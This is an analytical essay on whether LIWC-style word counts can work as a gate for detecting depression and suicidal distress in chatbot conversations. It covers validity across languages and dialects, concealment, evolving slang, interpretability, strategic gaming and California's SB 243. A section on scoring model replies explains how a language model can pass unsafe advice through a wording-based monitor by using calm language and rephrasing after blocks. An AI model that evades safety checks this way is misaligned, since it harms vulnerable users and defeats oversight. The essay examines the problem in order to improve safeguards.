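### Three countries at once

*Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared languages directly by asking people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia to talk about their week. It reports that depressed participants used "I" more often in all three countries. This is some evidence that the link isn't limited to English, although the samples differed in much more than language.

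| | Northern Ireland | Italy | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed and healthy participants | 35 and 30 | 54 and 54 | 34 and 34 |
| Average age | 48 | 46 | 17 |
| Basis for "depressed" | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Questionnaire score |
| Average I-usage | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Average positive emotion score | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The Russian participants were school and college students without a diagnosis. Any differences between their speech and the Italians' could be due to language, culture, age, symptom severity or the dictionary. The study attributes some of the differences to culture, for example by linking Italians' lower use of pronouns to a culture that leaves more to context. Grammar is a simpler explanation. The Italian recordings averaged exactly zero for "they" words, though 108 people were describing a week of their lives, which must have involved other people.

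Whatever the cause, the differences between countries are too large for a shared threshold to work. Across the three countries, I-usage averaged 5.6% among depressed participants and 4.3% among healthy ones. The gap between Northern Ireland and Italy was almost three times as large as the gap between those two groups. A gate set at 6% would flag the average Northern Irish speaker but not the average Italian or Russian.

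### Whether translated dictionaries are equivalent

Translators can't just translate a LIWC list word by word. "Blue" can mean sad in English, but its Spanish and Romanian equivalents only name a colour, so it belongs among the negative emotion words only in English. Romanian also attaches "the" to the end of the noun, where matching whole words against a list would miss it. Even a perfect translation would produce different scores, because a common word in one language may have a rare equivalent in another.

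Researchers usually test a new dictionary by running it and the English dictionary on translations of the same texts. *Beyond English* reports the average correlations between the two sets of scores.

| Language | Texts compared | Average correlation with English LIWC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | More than 5,500 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 83 | 0.65 |
| Serbian | 141 | 0.65 |
| Romanian | 35 books | 0.52 |

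The correlations behind these averages vary widely between categories, and developers of some dictionaries, including Russian ones, published no such validation data. The correlations also don't show that a threshold set for one language will work in another. If the Spanish version gave every text twice the English score, the correlation would be 1, but a gate with the English threshold would fire far too often.

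Dudău and Sava (2021), in *Performing Multilingual Analysis With Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count 2015 (LIWC2015)*, point out that studies comparing average scores found medium to large differences between language versions in many categories. They tested the English, Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Romanian dictionaries on parallel texts, which keeps the content constant and avoids the mixture of causes in the three-country study. They consider LIWC useful for multilingual research but conclude that researchers need to standardise scores within each language before comparing them. For a gate, that means taking the norm from text in the user's own language.

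### Group norms

Dudău and Sava's advice is practical because software can usually identify a message's language from the text alone. The provider needs a suitable collection of chat messages in each language and a rule for people who mix languages or write in a second language.

Norms for dialects are harder to apply. Dorn and colleagues' measure of AAVE is approximate, partly because the software it uses to analyse grammar works less well on the dialect. People also change how they write depending on the situation, so a provider would have to reassess each message.

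Using separate norms for each race would require the provider to ask users for their race or guess it. Guessing from dialect would misclassify Black users who write in standard English and non-Black users who write in African American Vernacular English. If the provider asked, it would have to keep a record of users' race alongside scores that are supposed to indicate mental illness, and many users would reasonably refuse to answer.

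Norms can adjust for a group's average score, but even with perfect information they correct only part of the problem. In the example with two groups, raising group B's threshold from 1.5 to 1.8 would reduce its false-alarm rate to 6.7%, the same as group A's. But the gate would then flag only 6.7% of the depressed people in group B, compared with 10.7% in group A. An alarm about group B would still be uninformative, because the score isn't linked to depression in that group.

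Group-specific norms can also hide real distress. Providers rarely know which users are depressed, so they would probably calculate each group's norm from everyone in it. If the measure worked, a group with more depression would have a higher norm, and the gate would treat part of that group's distress as normal.

### Personal baselines

Comparing people with their own past messages avoids assigning them to groups, but the provider has to recognise each user over time and keep either their messages or their scores. Keeping scores conflicts with Kreindler's advice not to store psychological scores. A new user has no baseline, and someone who starts using a chatbot while depressed has a baseline that already includes the depression.

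The Korean study tested this approach on changes between visits two to four months apart. Patients' depression worsened from minimal or mild to at least moderate in 24 of 212 intervals. A model that used only changes in LIWC scores identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.344, worse than guessing. When the researchers redefined worsening as a rise of at least 50% in the depression score, the AUROC was 0.631. They suggest that word use changed most in patients who were already severely depressed, whose further decline didn't count under the first definition.

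That explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the first result, and the small number of cases makes the estimates imprecise. The pattern would also be a problem for a gate, because it would be least sensitive to people becoming severely depressed for the first time.

### Local dictionaries

A dictionary made for a particular community can include words that a translated list leaves out. Lyu and colleagues added Chinese dictionaries of suicide-related language, morality, and individualism and collectivism to the Chinese version of LIWC. The correlation between predicted and actual depression scores rose from 0.26 to 0.33. Words for psychological pain were the category most strongly correlated with depression, at 0.19.

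The improvement wasn't consistent, because a random forest model did slightly worse with the extra dictionaries (0.20 instead of 0.23). The best model still explained only 10% of the variation in depression. Local dictionaries are worth trying, but this isn't strong evidence that they can make a gate accurate.

The provider can add some dialect words to its lists without knowing anything about the individual user. For example, it can add "iont" to the pronoun list for everyone because the spelling has no competing meaning in standard English. That doesn't work when groups use the same words differently. "You're a fool" may be an insult or friendly teasing, and Dorn and colleagues cite it as a phrase that White readers may misunderstand when Black speakers use it. The provider would need people from each community to help compile the lists, and independent measures of distress to check that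 the new words improve them.

Rai's results suggest that this remedy is limited too. The model trained on Black users could learn from any words, phrases and topics in their posts, not just a list written by outsiders, but its correlation on other Black users was still only 0.126.

Rai and colleagues want developers to show that a model works equally well across racial groups before anyone uses it in research or clinical practice. Developers would need demographic information only from test volunteers, not from every user. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 6.7% and 11.5%, the test would need about 550 people without depression in each group, and more to compare how many true cases the gate misses.

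## Evidence on concealment and changed wording

A gate's errors can also change when the same people write differently, because a word count depends only on which words a message contains. In a 20-word message, replacing one listed word with an unlisted one lowers the category score by 5 percentage points, even if the writer feels the same.

Wording can fail to reflect meaning in at least three ways. People in distress may hide it or describe it indirectly, even when they aren't trying to evade a detector. Online communities may adopt new words after a platform blocks the old ones. A language model can write in almost any emotional style, regardless of what it recommends.

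### Distress that people don't state

People often keep suicidal thoughts private. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (2018) reports on a survey of 14,322 adults, 719 of whom had had such thoughts in the past year. Of those 719, 48% hadn't disclosed them.

Phrase lists depend on wording, and people's answers to questions about suicide can too. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* (2015), 332 people answered "no" when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. When follow-up questions used other words, 46 of them (14%) reported having thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves, and another 38% reported more passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead. Some may have been hiding their thoughts at first, but others may not have considered them "serious".

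Outright denial is harder to measure, because researchers need another source for the truth. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* (2025) compared patients' answers with their earlier ones. In more than 23,000 visits to a children's hospital that screened all its patients, it found 74 instances of a patient denying a suicide attempt they had previously disclosed. Denial was more likely when the patient had come in for a medical problem rather than a psychological one. These figures don't give a rate of denial, since most patients had no attempt to deny, and the method can't identify anyone who never disclosed an attempt.

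The largest body of evidence compares whether people expressed suicidal thoughts with whether they later died by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 such studies. Of the people who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, and in studies outside psychiatric care the figure was 22%. A gate that detected every suicidal statement in those assessments would have missed more than half of the people who died.

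Many of the other 59% may have answered truthfully. The assessments often took place years before the death, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of these people developed suicidal thoughts later. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* (2025), a Swedish study, found suicidality in the hospital and specialist records of only 24% of people in the two years before their suicide, but clinicians often hadn't assessed the risk. None of these studies measures how often people deny having suicidal thoughts before an attempt. That would require asking people shortly beforehand and checking their answers against independent evidence of what they were thinking.

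People may also type things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, recorded what adolescents typed on their own phones. About 12% of the entries their software flagged as suicide-related were in apps that probably didn't involve talking to anyone, such as browsers and notes. A chatbot might receive some similar disclosures, and a gate could respond to the explicit ones. But Bloom and colleagues caution that some people may go through a suicidal crisis without typing anything about suicide.

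### Words that change under moderation

Blocking a word gives people who want to discuss the subject a reason to use another one. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) summarises a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of Instagram communities that promoted eating disorders. Users there had adopted altered versions of banned tags. Posts with the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the larger community of people with eating disorders. A filter that recognised only the original spellings would have missed some of the most worrying material.

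In a later study of more than two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that unusual spellings became more common over time in this community. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021) describes research on self-harm tags by Moreno and colleagues, who followed several ambiguous tags after Instagram blocked searches for the plain one. The number of search results for each ambiguous tag also grew substantially over 150 days.

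People probably change their wording for reasons besides moderation. A distinctive spelling can also show that someone belongs to a group, and *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) describes slang as a source of both group identity and secrecy. A gate's word list could therefore go out of date even if nobody were trying to get past it.

Studies of TikTok suggest that the problem has continued, though they measure different things. In *A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content*, Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of top videos under each tag that mentioned or included suicide or self-harm. They found altered spellings and euphemisms, but the highest shares were under tags about prevention and awareness, partly because the measure also counts helpful videos that mention suicide in order to prevent it. *Digital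 mental health and hidden support* (2025) found that 82.2% of titles on posts about self-harm didn't mention mental illness. None of the posts carried TikTok's warning for sensitive content, which the study suggests may be due to the indirect language.

These results come from public platforms, where people need tags to find each other. Someone talking to a chatbot has no audience, so they have less reason to use coded terms. They may still use vocabulary they learned on other sites, or rephrase a message because the last one triggered a helpline banner they didn't want.

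Updating a word list can restore some of the detection it loses when wording changes. Bloom and colleagues updated existing lists of suicide-related terms with the language that adolescents use on their phones, then tested the new list on 171,468 human-labelled entries, of which only 749 were about suicide. The list found 86% of those entries with a precision of 57%, and it outperformed two older lists not designed for young people. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, also found 86%, but with a precision of only 36%. The list therefore raised roughly 490 false alarms and the model 1,150. However, the model was given only a few examples, while the researchers had developed the list on similar data, so a newer or specially trained model might well do better than the list.

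The meaning of the listed words also depends on how they are used. Staff reviewed the suicide-related entries that the list flagged in one group of adolescents. They judged about 20% to be jokes or exaggeration and only 14.5% to be sincere statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made such jokes about as often as those without one.

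Bloom and colleagues say that young people who know about monitoring change their language to avoid it, so both lists and language models need regular updates. Their study doesn't measure how quickly performance declines. If, for example, 30% of disclosures moved to wording that the list didn't cover, its recall would fall from 86% to about 60% (0.86 × 0.7). The number of alarms would also fall, and a company that tracked only alarms could mistake this for an improvement in its users' mental health.

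### Emotional style as a setting

A gate that scores a model's replies has a different problem, because the model can use the language of a calm or a depressed person without being in either state. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) turned this ability into a numerical setting. The researchers added parameters, less than 0.1% of the original model's total, that feed chosen psychological scores into every layer. They trained these parameters on social media and blog posts, using another model's estimates of each text's psychological scores. To get text typical of a very depressed person, a user sets depression to +3, three standard deviations above average.

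To test the system, the researchers generated groups of five short texts at settings of −3, 0 and +3. Two experts with PhDs, who didn't know the settings, sorted the groups into low, neutral and high ten times for each trait. Their average accuracy was 87.3% for the five main personality traits and 96.7% for depression and life satisfaction, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Those are impressive results for small models, but the task was fairly easy. The experts could compare several texts from each setting, and the +3 setting was extreme. If depression scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 740 would score that high or higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 73% accurate when it judged groups at five levels instead of three, compared with 20% expected by chance. The experts judged the overall impression, so the accuracy figures don't show how far LIWC scores moved.

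PsychAdapter also did not keep the content constant. The text it generated to sound extraverted was about parties, and the text it generated to sound depressed described loneliness. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) give better evidence, in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, that style can change while content stays much the same. They had three language models polish or rephrase texts by people. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1, but the rewrites generally varied less in writing complexity than the originals.

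In a gate on replies, a calm or warm score isn't evidence of safe advice, because a chatbot can use gentle, sympathetic words to tell someone to stop taking their medication. Soothing language can also accompany harm to the user's mood. Receptiviti lists a 2026 preprint by Chi and colleagues that used 178,800 Reddit posts and found that language models' replies to people venting both calmed and escalated distress.

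Retrying after a block can make this worse. Suppose a gate blocks 70% of unsafe replies because of their wording, and the software requests a new reply after each block. If each new reply gives the same unsafe advice in different words and has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that one gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The user would see the version with the mildest language, or close to it.

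### Can people control their function words?

Defenders of word counts can reply that small words, such as "I" and "the", are hard to fake. Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) write in *Secret Keepers* that linguistic markers in general are "often difficult to consciously conceal", but they offer this as background and don't test it.

Human writers may plausibly find it hard to hide their psychological state in their function words, because they use these words constantly and probably choose most of them without thinking. But the correlation between depression and use of "I" comes from the writing of people who weren't trying to hide anything, so it doesn't establish that the pattern would persist if they were. A direct test would ask depressed people to write as if they were well and check whether their use of "I" stayed high.

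Someone who wants to hide distress may be able to lower their I-usage by changing the subject. In Tuck's experiment, whether students wrote a sad or a happy story affected their I-usage much more than their depressive symptoms did. A person who talks about work to avoid talking about themselves will probably say "I" less without trying.

The defence also fails once a model has rewritten the text, because the model then chooses the function words. *Secret Keepers* prints part of a student's essay about a rainy week, in which 7 of 59 words are first-person singular pronouns (11.9%). In a GPT-3.5-era rephrasing, 4 of 42 are (9.5%). This is one example, but the drop is about four times the gap between the two PHQ-8 groups in the ChatGPT histories. If every user's messages went through the same rewriting, the gate might still rank people in a similar order, but it would need a new norm. If only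 some users had a writing assistant, the score would partly measure who used one.

The larger study compared word counts with people's questionnaire scores before and after rewriting:

| Trait and word category | Correlation in original text | Correlation after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism and negative emotion words | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Extraversion and pronouns | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Loyalty and words about friends | 0.075 | 0.060 |
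| Age and words about the future | −0.09 | −0.037 |

Sourati and colleagues describe the last three links as weakened because they were no longer statistically significant, but the correlation for extraversion barely changed. The link most relevant to a distress gate, between neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) and negative emotion words, was fully preserved. Ordinary polishing therefore doesn't necessarily remove signs of distress. But the instructions in this study were neutral, and a request for a more cheerful version could lead the model to remove negative emotion words.

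### A difference of degree

Changed wording also affects classifiers that learn from examples. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the original texts and tested them on the rewritten ones. For personality, the average F1 score fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Guessing would score 0.514, so the classifiers lost about 40% of their advantage over chance. For age group, they lost about 85%. Retraining them on rewritten texts might recover some of the loss. In Resende's comparison of toxicity tools, a change of spelling sharply raised the scores of two trained models but did not change those of the word-list tools.

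Unlike a word list, a learned classifier can sometimes use the rest of the sentence to interpret a word it has rarely seen. How much this helps depends on the model and the setting. In the Tessa test, a language-model judge caught nearly all the unsafe dieting requests, while the keyword list caught about half. However, Bloom's updated list beat GPT-4o mini.

None of these studies measures a LIWC-based gate before and after people have a reason to change their wording. To test this with users, researchers could randomly tell some participants that software will score their messages for distress, and assess everyone's symptoms separately with an interview or questionnaire. They could tell a third group the same thing and show it the word list, to test whether publishing a rule makes evasion easier. If the gate began with the 48.7% sensitivity of the ChatGPT-history classifier, each group would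 need about 385 people with symptoms for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity.

To test a word-count gate on language models, clinicians could label a set of replies as safe or unsafe based only on the advice, and researchers could record the gate's errors. Developers would then adjust the model until more of its replies passed the gate, and the clinicians would label a new set without seeing the gate's scores. Running a learned classifier on both sets would show whether the gate or the classifier lost more accuracy.

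## Whether a readable rule makes a weak detector safer

Publishing a gate's word list may help people evade the gate, but also lets outsiders check how it works. This transparency is the main reason to prefer a word count to a neural network.

### The case for a rule people can read

A word count gives the same message the same score every time, which a language-model judge may not do. Counting words takes almost no computing power and can be done on the user's own phone, so nobody else has to see the message. A company can also keep a word list unchanged for years, whereas a language model's judgements may shift with each update.

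People can also trace a list's mistakes to particular words. Pury traced much of the "anger" in the pager messages to the word "CRITICAL" in messages from one computer. Hunter and Grant found a misspelled slur in LIWC-22's dictionary. If a word-list gate flags a programmer who asked how to kill a process, the programmer can point to "kill" and explain the error, whereas someone flagged by a neural network can often say only that the result is wrong.

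In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can understand. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether the error mattered. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

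A readable rule also shows what it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. Readability sometimes improves accuracy too. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results revealed false assumptions and faults in the data, and correcting these helped much more than changing the algorithm.

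But Rudin's proposed mandate would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise recommends aiming for an interpretable model "as accurate as the black box". Rudin expects to find such models mainly where the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. A chat message doesn't consist of such features, and turning it into word counts discards most of the information a reader would use.

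Word lists sometimes meet the condition anyway. Bloom's list of suicide-related terms beat GPT-4o mini, and LIWC predicted depression from Facebook posts nearly as well as BERT. But in the Tessa test, a language-model judge did far better than the keyword list.

The Facebook result also shows a limit of Rudin's rule, because LIWC nearly matched a detector that was too weak for a gate. The rule is a sensible way to choose between two equally accurate models, but it doesn't establish that either is accurate enough to use.

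A company that wants reasons it can inspect does not have to rely on word counts such as a sadness score. *HarmAnalyst*, by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, describes a system that screens requests to a language model by building a tree of possible consequences. The tree lists what someone could do with a helpful answer, who might benefit or suffer, and how severe, likely and immediate each effect would be. The system then combines these into a harm score using adjustable weights. It had an AUROC of at least 0.88 in preliminary tests. However, it classifies harmful requests, not distressed people, and a reader of the tree still has to judge whether its estimates are right.

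### What a correct explanation leaves out

Suppose a gate flags the nine-word message about friends who never call and explains that "I", "my" and "me" make up a third of its words. The explanation is complete and correct, but it only explains the alarm. Rudin makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. To decide whether the gate protects anyone, its designers need to know more:

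| What they need to know | Example | How they could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule | The gate fires when I-usage is above 12% | Read the word list, norm and threshold |
| Whether the score measures risk | Distressed users say "I" more often | Compare scores with clinical interviews |
| The error rates | The gate catches half of true cases and flags a third of other users | Test it on a representative sample of users |
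| What the response achieves | Users who see a helpline banner are more likely to get help | Randomly vary the response and follow the users |

A readable rule supplies only the top row. It can make the other research easier by showing testers which words to vary, but they can't learn from it how many distressed people never say "I".

LIWC's authenticity score shows how much the first two rows can differ. Its developers derived the formula from studies in which people told the truth or lied. LIWC's help page now says the score has less to do with deception than with self-monitoring, or how carefully people watch what they say. The developers knew the formula but needed years of further research to work out what it measured.

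The right to contest an alarm has a similar limit. A user can show that the gate misclassified "kill", but if it correctly counted "I", the user can only argue that the link between using that word often and depression doesn't apply to them. To prove that, they would have to disclose more about their mental health. The right also doesn't help people the gate misses, since they have no alarm to contest.

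The philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. In London's view, when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining it. Unlike aspirin in those decades, a word-count gate has a mechanism anyone can follow but lacks evidence of benefit.

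In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods for explaining a black-box model's individual predictions are unlikely to make those predictions trustworthy, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but concludes that developers should build models that don't need them. A word count avoids the criticism of added explanations because its explanation is the actual calculation, but it still needs thorough validation.

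### Whether clear models help people catch mistakes

Companies could have a person review each alarm, in the hope that a readable rule helps the reviewer notice errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight.

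People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though doing so would usually have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down from New York levels to typical American ones.

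Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the difference between the clear and black-box versions essentially disappeared.

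The participants were members of the public estimating prices, not trained moderators reading about suicide. The model predicted much better than most word counts do, explaining 82% of the variation in prices. A few highlighted words may be easier to absorb than a formula, so the harm from showing them could be smaller. Still, a company shouldn't assume that highlighting "sad" will help a reviewer notice that the writer is describing a film.

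Based on the third experiment, one easy precaution would be to have reviewers read the message and record their own judgement before they see the score. The warning note would be harder to reproduce in practice, because someone has to know which messages are unusual. Neither measure helps with missed cases if reviewers see only the messages the gate flags.

### When people adapt to the rule

In computer science, strategic classification is the study of people who change what a classifier measures to get a better result. In the usual model, a person learns or guesses the rule, then changes their score if they would gain more from a different decision than they would lose by making the change. The designer tries to choose a rule that still works after everyone has done this.

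Keeping a rule secret to stop people gaming it can backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customers repay their loans if their true score is at least 50, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. If the bank announces a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank hides the cutoff and customers guess that it is 55. Those with scores from 50 to 55 raise them only to 55, and those with scores from 55 to 60 leave theirs unchanged. The bank rejects all of them, although they would have repaid. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the difference in error between a hidden and a published classifier the "price of opacity", and derives conditions under which hiding the classifier increases the error.

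The bank benefits from publishing only because customers can't inflate their scores by more than 10 points. A word count has no comparable limit, because anyone can reduce I-usage to zero in a short message by leaving out the pronouns, with almost no effort. If everyone can reach zero, no threshold can separate distressed writers from the rest. Even with a limit, a gate that allowed for evasion would need a lower threshold, and people who weren't distressed would have to edit their messages to stay below it.

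Rudin responds to the worry about gaming by arguing that a well-designed measure should make it harmless. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can improve their score only by becoming more creditworthy. That is a good standard, but I-usage fails it because avoiding "I" doesn't relieve depression. A list of explicit suicidal statements also fails it, though many people who make such statements may want someone to respond.

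Some users could instead want to trigger an alarm, if it brings a more capable model or a quicker human response. They could learn from a published list which words to add, and that would increase false alarms.

If the word list is secret, outsiders can't find a misspelled entry or a missing dialect word, and determined users can still discover much of the rule by experiment. If one listed word in a 20-word message triggers a banner, a user can identify it in at most 20 attempts by deleting a different word each time. Knowledge of a hidden rule also spreads unevenly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which people learned about a hidden scoring rule from others like themselves, and differences in what each group could learn led to unfair outcomes. The same could happen with a gate if members of one online community shared ways to avoid it and everyone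 else kept triggering it.

### How open LIWC is

Most of the case for readable rules assumes that the people affected can read them, but with LIWC that depends on who they are. LIWC's *End User License Agreement*, dated April 2024, prohibits academic users from sharing, modifying or reverse engineering the program or any of its components. It also limits the academic version to research that earns no revenue and involves no commercial partner. Companies, nonprofits and government agencies need a separate paid licence from Receptiviti, according to LIWC's *FAQ*.

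These terms make a public audit harder, although charging for software is reasonable. A university researcher working with a chatbot company to check its gate would need a commercial licence, as would a regulator. A user who wanted to know why a gate had flagged them couldn't buy the academic version.

Some of this can be avoided. Academic users of the Team Communication Toolkit, a program for analysing conversations, get LIWC's 2007 word lists with it and can ask LIWC's developers for a newer version. A company could negotiate the right to publish the parts of the dictionary it uses, or build its gate on a list that is already public.

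The four summary measures are less open than the category scores. According to LIWC's help page, users can compute the measures by going back to the original research articles, but the algorithms are proprietary and the page gives no formulas. The program also converts each result to a percentile from 1 to 99, so reproducing a score exactly would require the averages and spreads behind that conversion.

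This matters for suicide risk because authenticity and clout were two of the four measures that distinguished people at some risk in both of Lao's groups. Rudin counts a proprietary formula as a black box even if it is simple enough to understand. By that definition, a gate built on these measures would be a black box to its users. An operator that published every word but kept its norm and threshold secret would create much the same problem, because outsiders couldn't work out which messages would trigger an alarm.

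### What California's law requires

Measuring suicidal thoughts is now a legal matter in California. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs but excludes those used only for customer service, the setting of Kreindler's experiment. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol, so they can't keep it completely secret.

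One sentence deals directly with measurement: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The law defines "video game" and "operator" but not "evidence-based". A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court may eventually have to decide what "evidence-based" means.

On any sensible reading, a company shouldn't be able to satisfy the law by citing the number of articles that have used LIWC. LIWC's *Discover The World of Words* advertises more than 20,000 such scientific articles and describes the program's dimensions as validated by respected laboratories. But the count doesn't show what those articles studied or found. An article that uses LIWC to study political speeches is no evidence about how well it measures suicidal thoughts, and even a study of suicidal thoughts may find that the program measures them badly.

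A better defence would cite specific findings, such as Entwistle's correlation of 0.16 between I-usage and recent suicidality. That might be enough if "evidence-based" only requires some published link. But the law requires methods of *measuring* suicidal ideation, and a correlation of 0.16 leaves more than 97% of the variation unexplained. The duty to refer users also applies when someone "expresses" such thoughts, which calls for recognising statements rather than inferring a state of mind from pronouns. Bloom's list, which detected 86% of suicide-related entries in adolescents' typing, has a much stronger evidence base for that purpose, though a company would still have to test it on its own users.

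The law's reporting rules won't reveal whether a method works. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols. Consider two invented gates, each serving a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal thoughts, with at most one referral per user:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals reported | 2,000 | 2,000 |
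| Referrals to users who expressed suicidal thoughts | 1,200 | 150 |
| False alarms | 800 | 1,850 |
| Missed users | 300 | 1,350 |

Gate A finds eight times as many people, but the two companies would report the same number. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits and published summaries of the results. The enacted law contains none of these requirements. Even the extra counts wouldn't have revealed missed cases, although an auditor could have looked for them.

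A later bill, SB 1119, amends a different section from the one on measurement, as LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows. The Assembly passed it in August 2026. Some protections avoid the measurement problem. SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours, which requires only a clock. The child-safety bills that California's governor signed in September 2026 limit chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

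Other states face the same lack of information. By the end of July 2026, 16 had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The report finds a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and recommends that laws require transparency so that outsiders can study the effects. For a gate, that would mean publishing the error rates along with the word list.

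### Uses that don't depend on judging one person

Weak measures can still be useful when nobody acts on an individual score. A company could track average word use across its users to notice whether a new version of its chatbot coincides with a change. Over two weeks in the ChatGPT histories, I-usage was 0.46 percentage points higher among people with more symptoms than among the others, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the share of users with such symptoms rose by 10 percentage points, average I-usage would rise by only about 0.046 points. That change would be far too small to notice in one person, but in a comparison of two separate groups of 100,000 users each, it would be about 3.4 times the standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

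A change in what users write about could produce the same rise. I-usage was 2.2 points higher in Tuck's sad stories than in the happy ones, so only about 2% of users' text would need to shift from happy subjects to sad ones. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version would rule out outside causes such as exam season. Because the rule is readable, analysts could then check which words changed and, with users' consent, read a sample of the messages. They might find more distress, or just a popular new feature for writing personal essays. The company can do the initial comparison with group totals and delete each person's score immediately.

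Researchers can likewise use word counts to find patterns worth testing. In the ChatGPT histories, the link between depression and words such as "she" pointed to conversations about relationships, which a single score from a neural network wouldn't have revealed. Yeh and colleagues similarly defend LIWC because it helps people interpret language even when it adds little to prediction. A wrong hypothesis wastes a researcher's time, but a later study can correct it before anyone sends a stranger to a user's home.

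Word lists can also help people audit a stronger detector. An auditor might suspect that a language-model judge treats swearing as anger, as the models in Dorn's study tended to do. A list can sort messages into those with and without swear words, and people who know the dialect can then label a sample from each group. The auditor can also delete only the swear word from a message and see whether the judge's score falls. Both tests need the list only to find swear words, not to determine how anyone feels.

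The same approach can find missed cases. An auditor could collect conversations that contain an explicit phrase about suicide but triggered no alarm, and have clinicians read a random sample. Many would be jokes, song lyrics or questions for a school essay. Any real disclosures would be errors the company could fix, and the auditor could use the same list of phrases to check whether the next version of the detector still made them.
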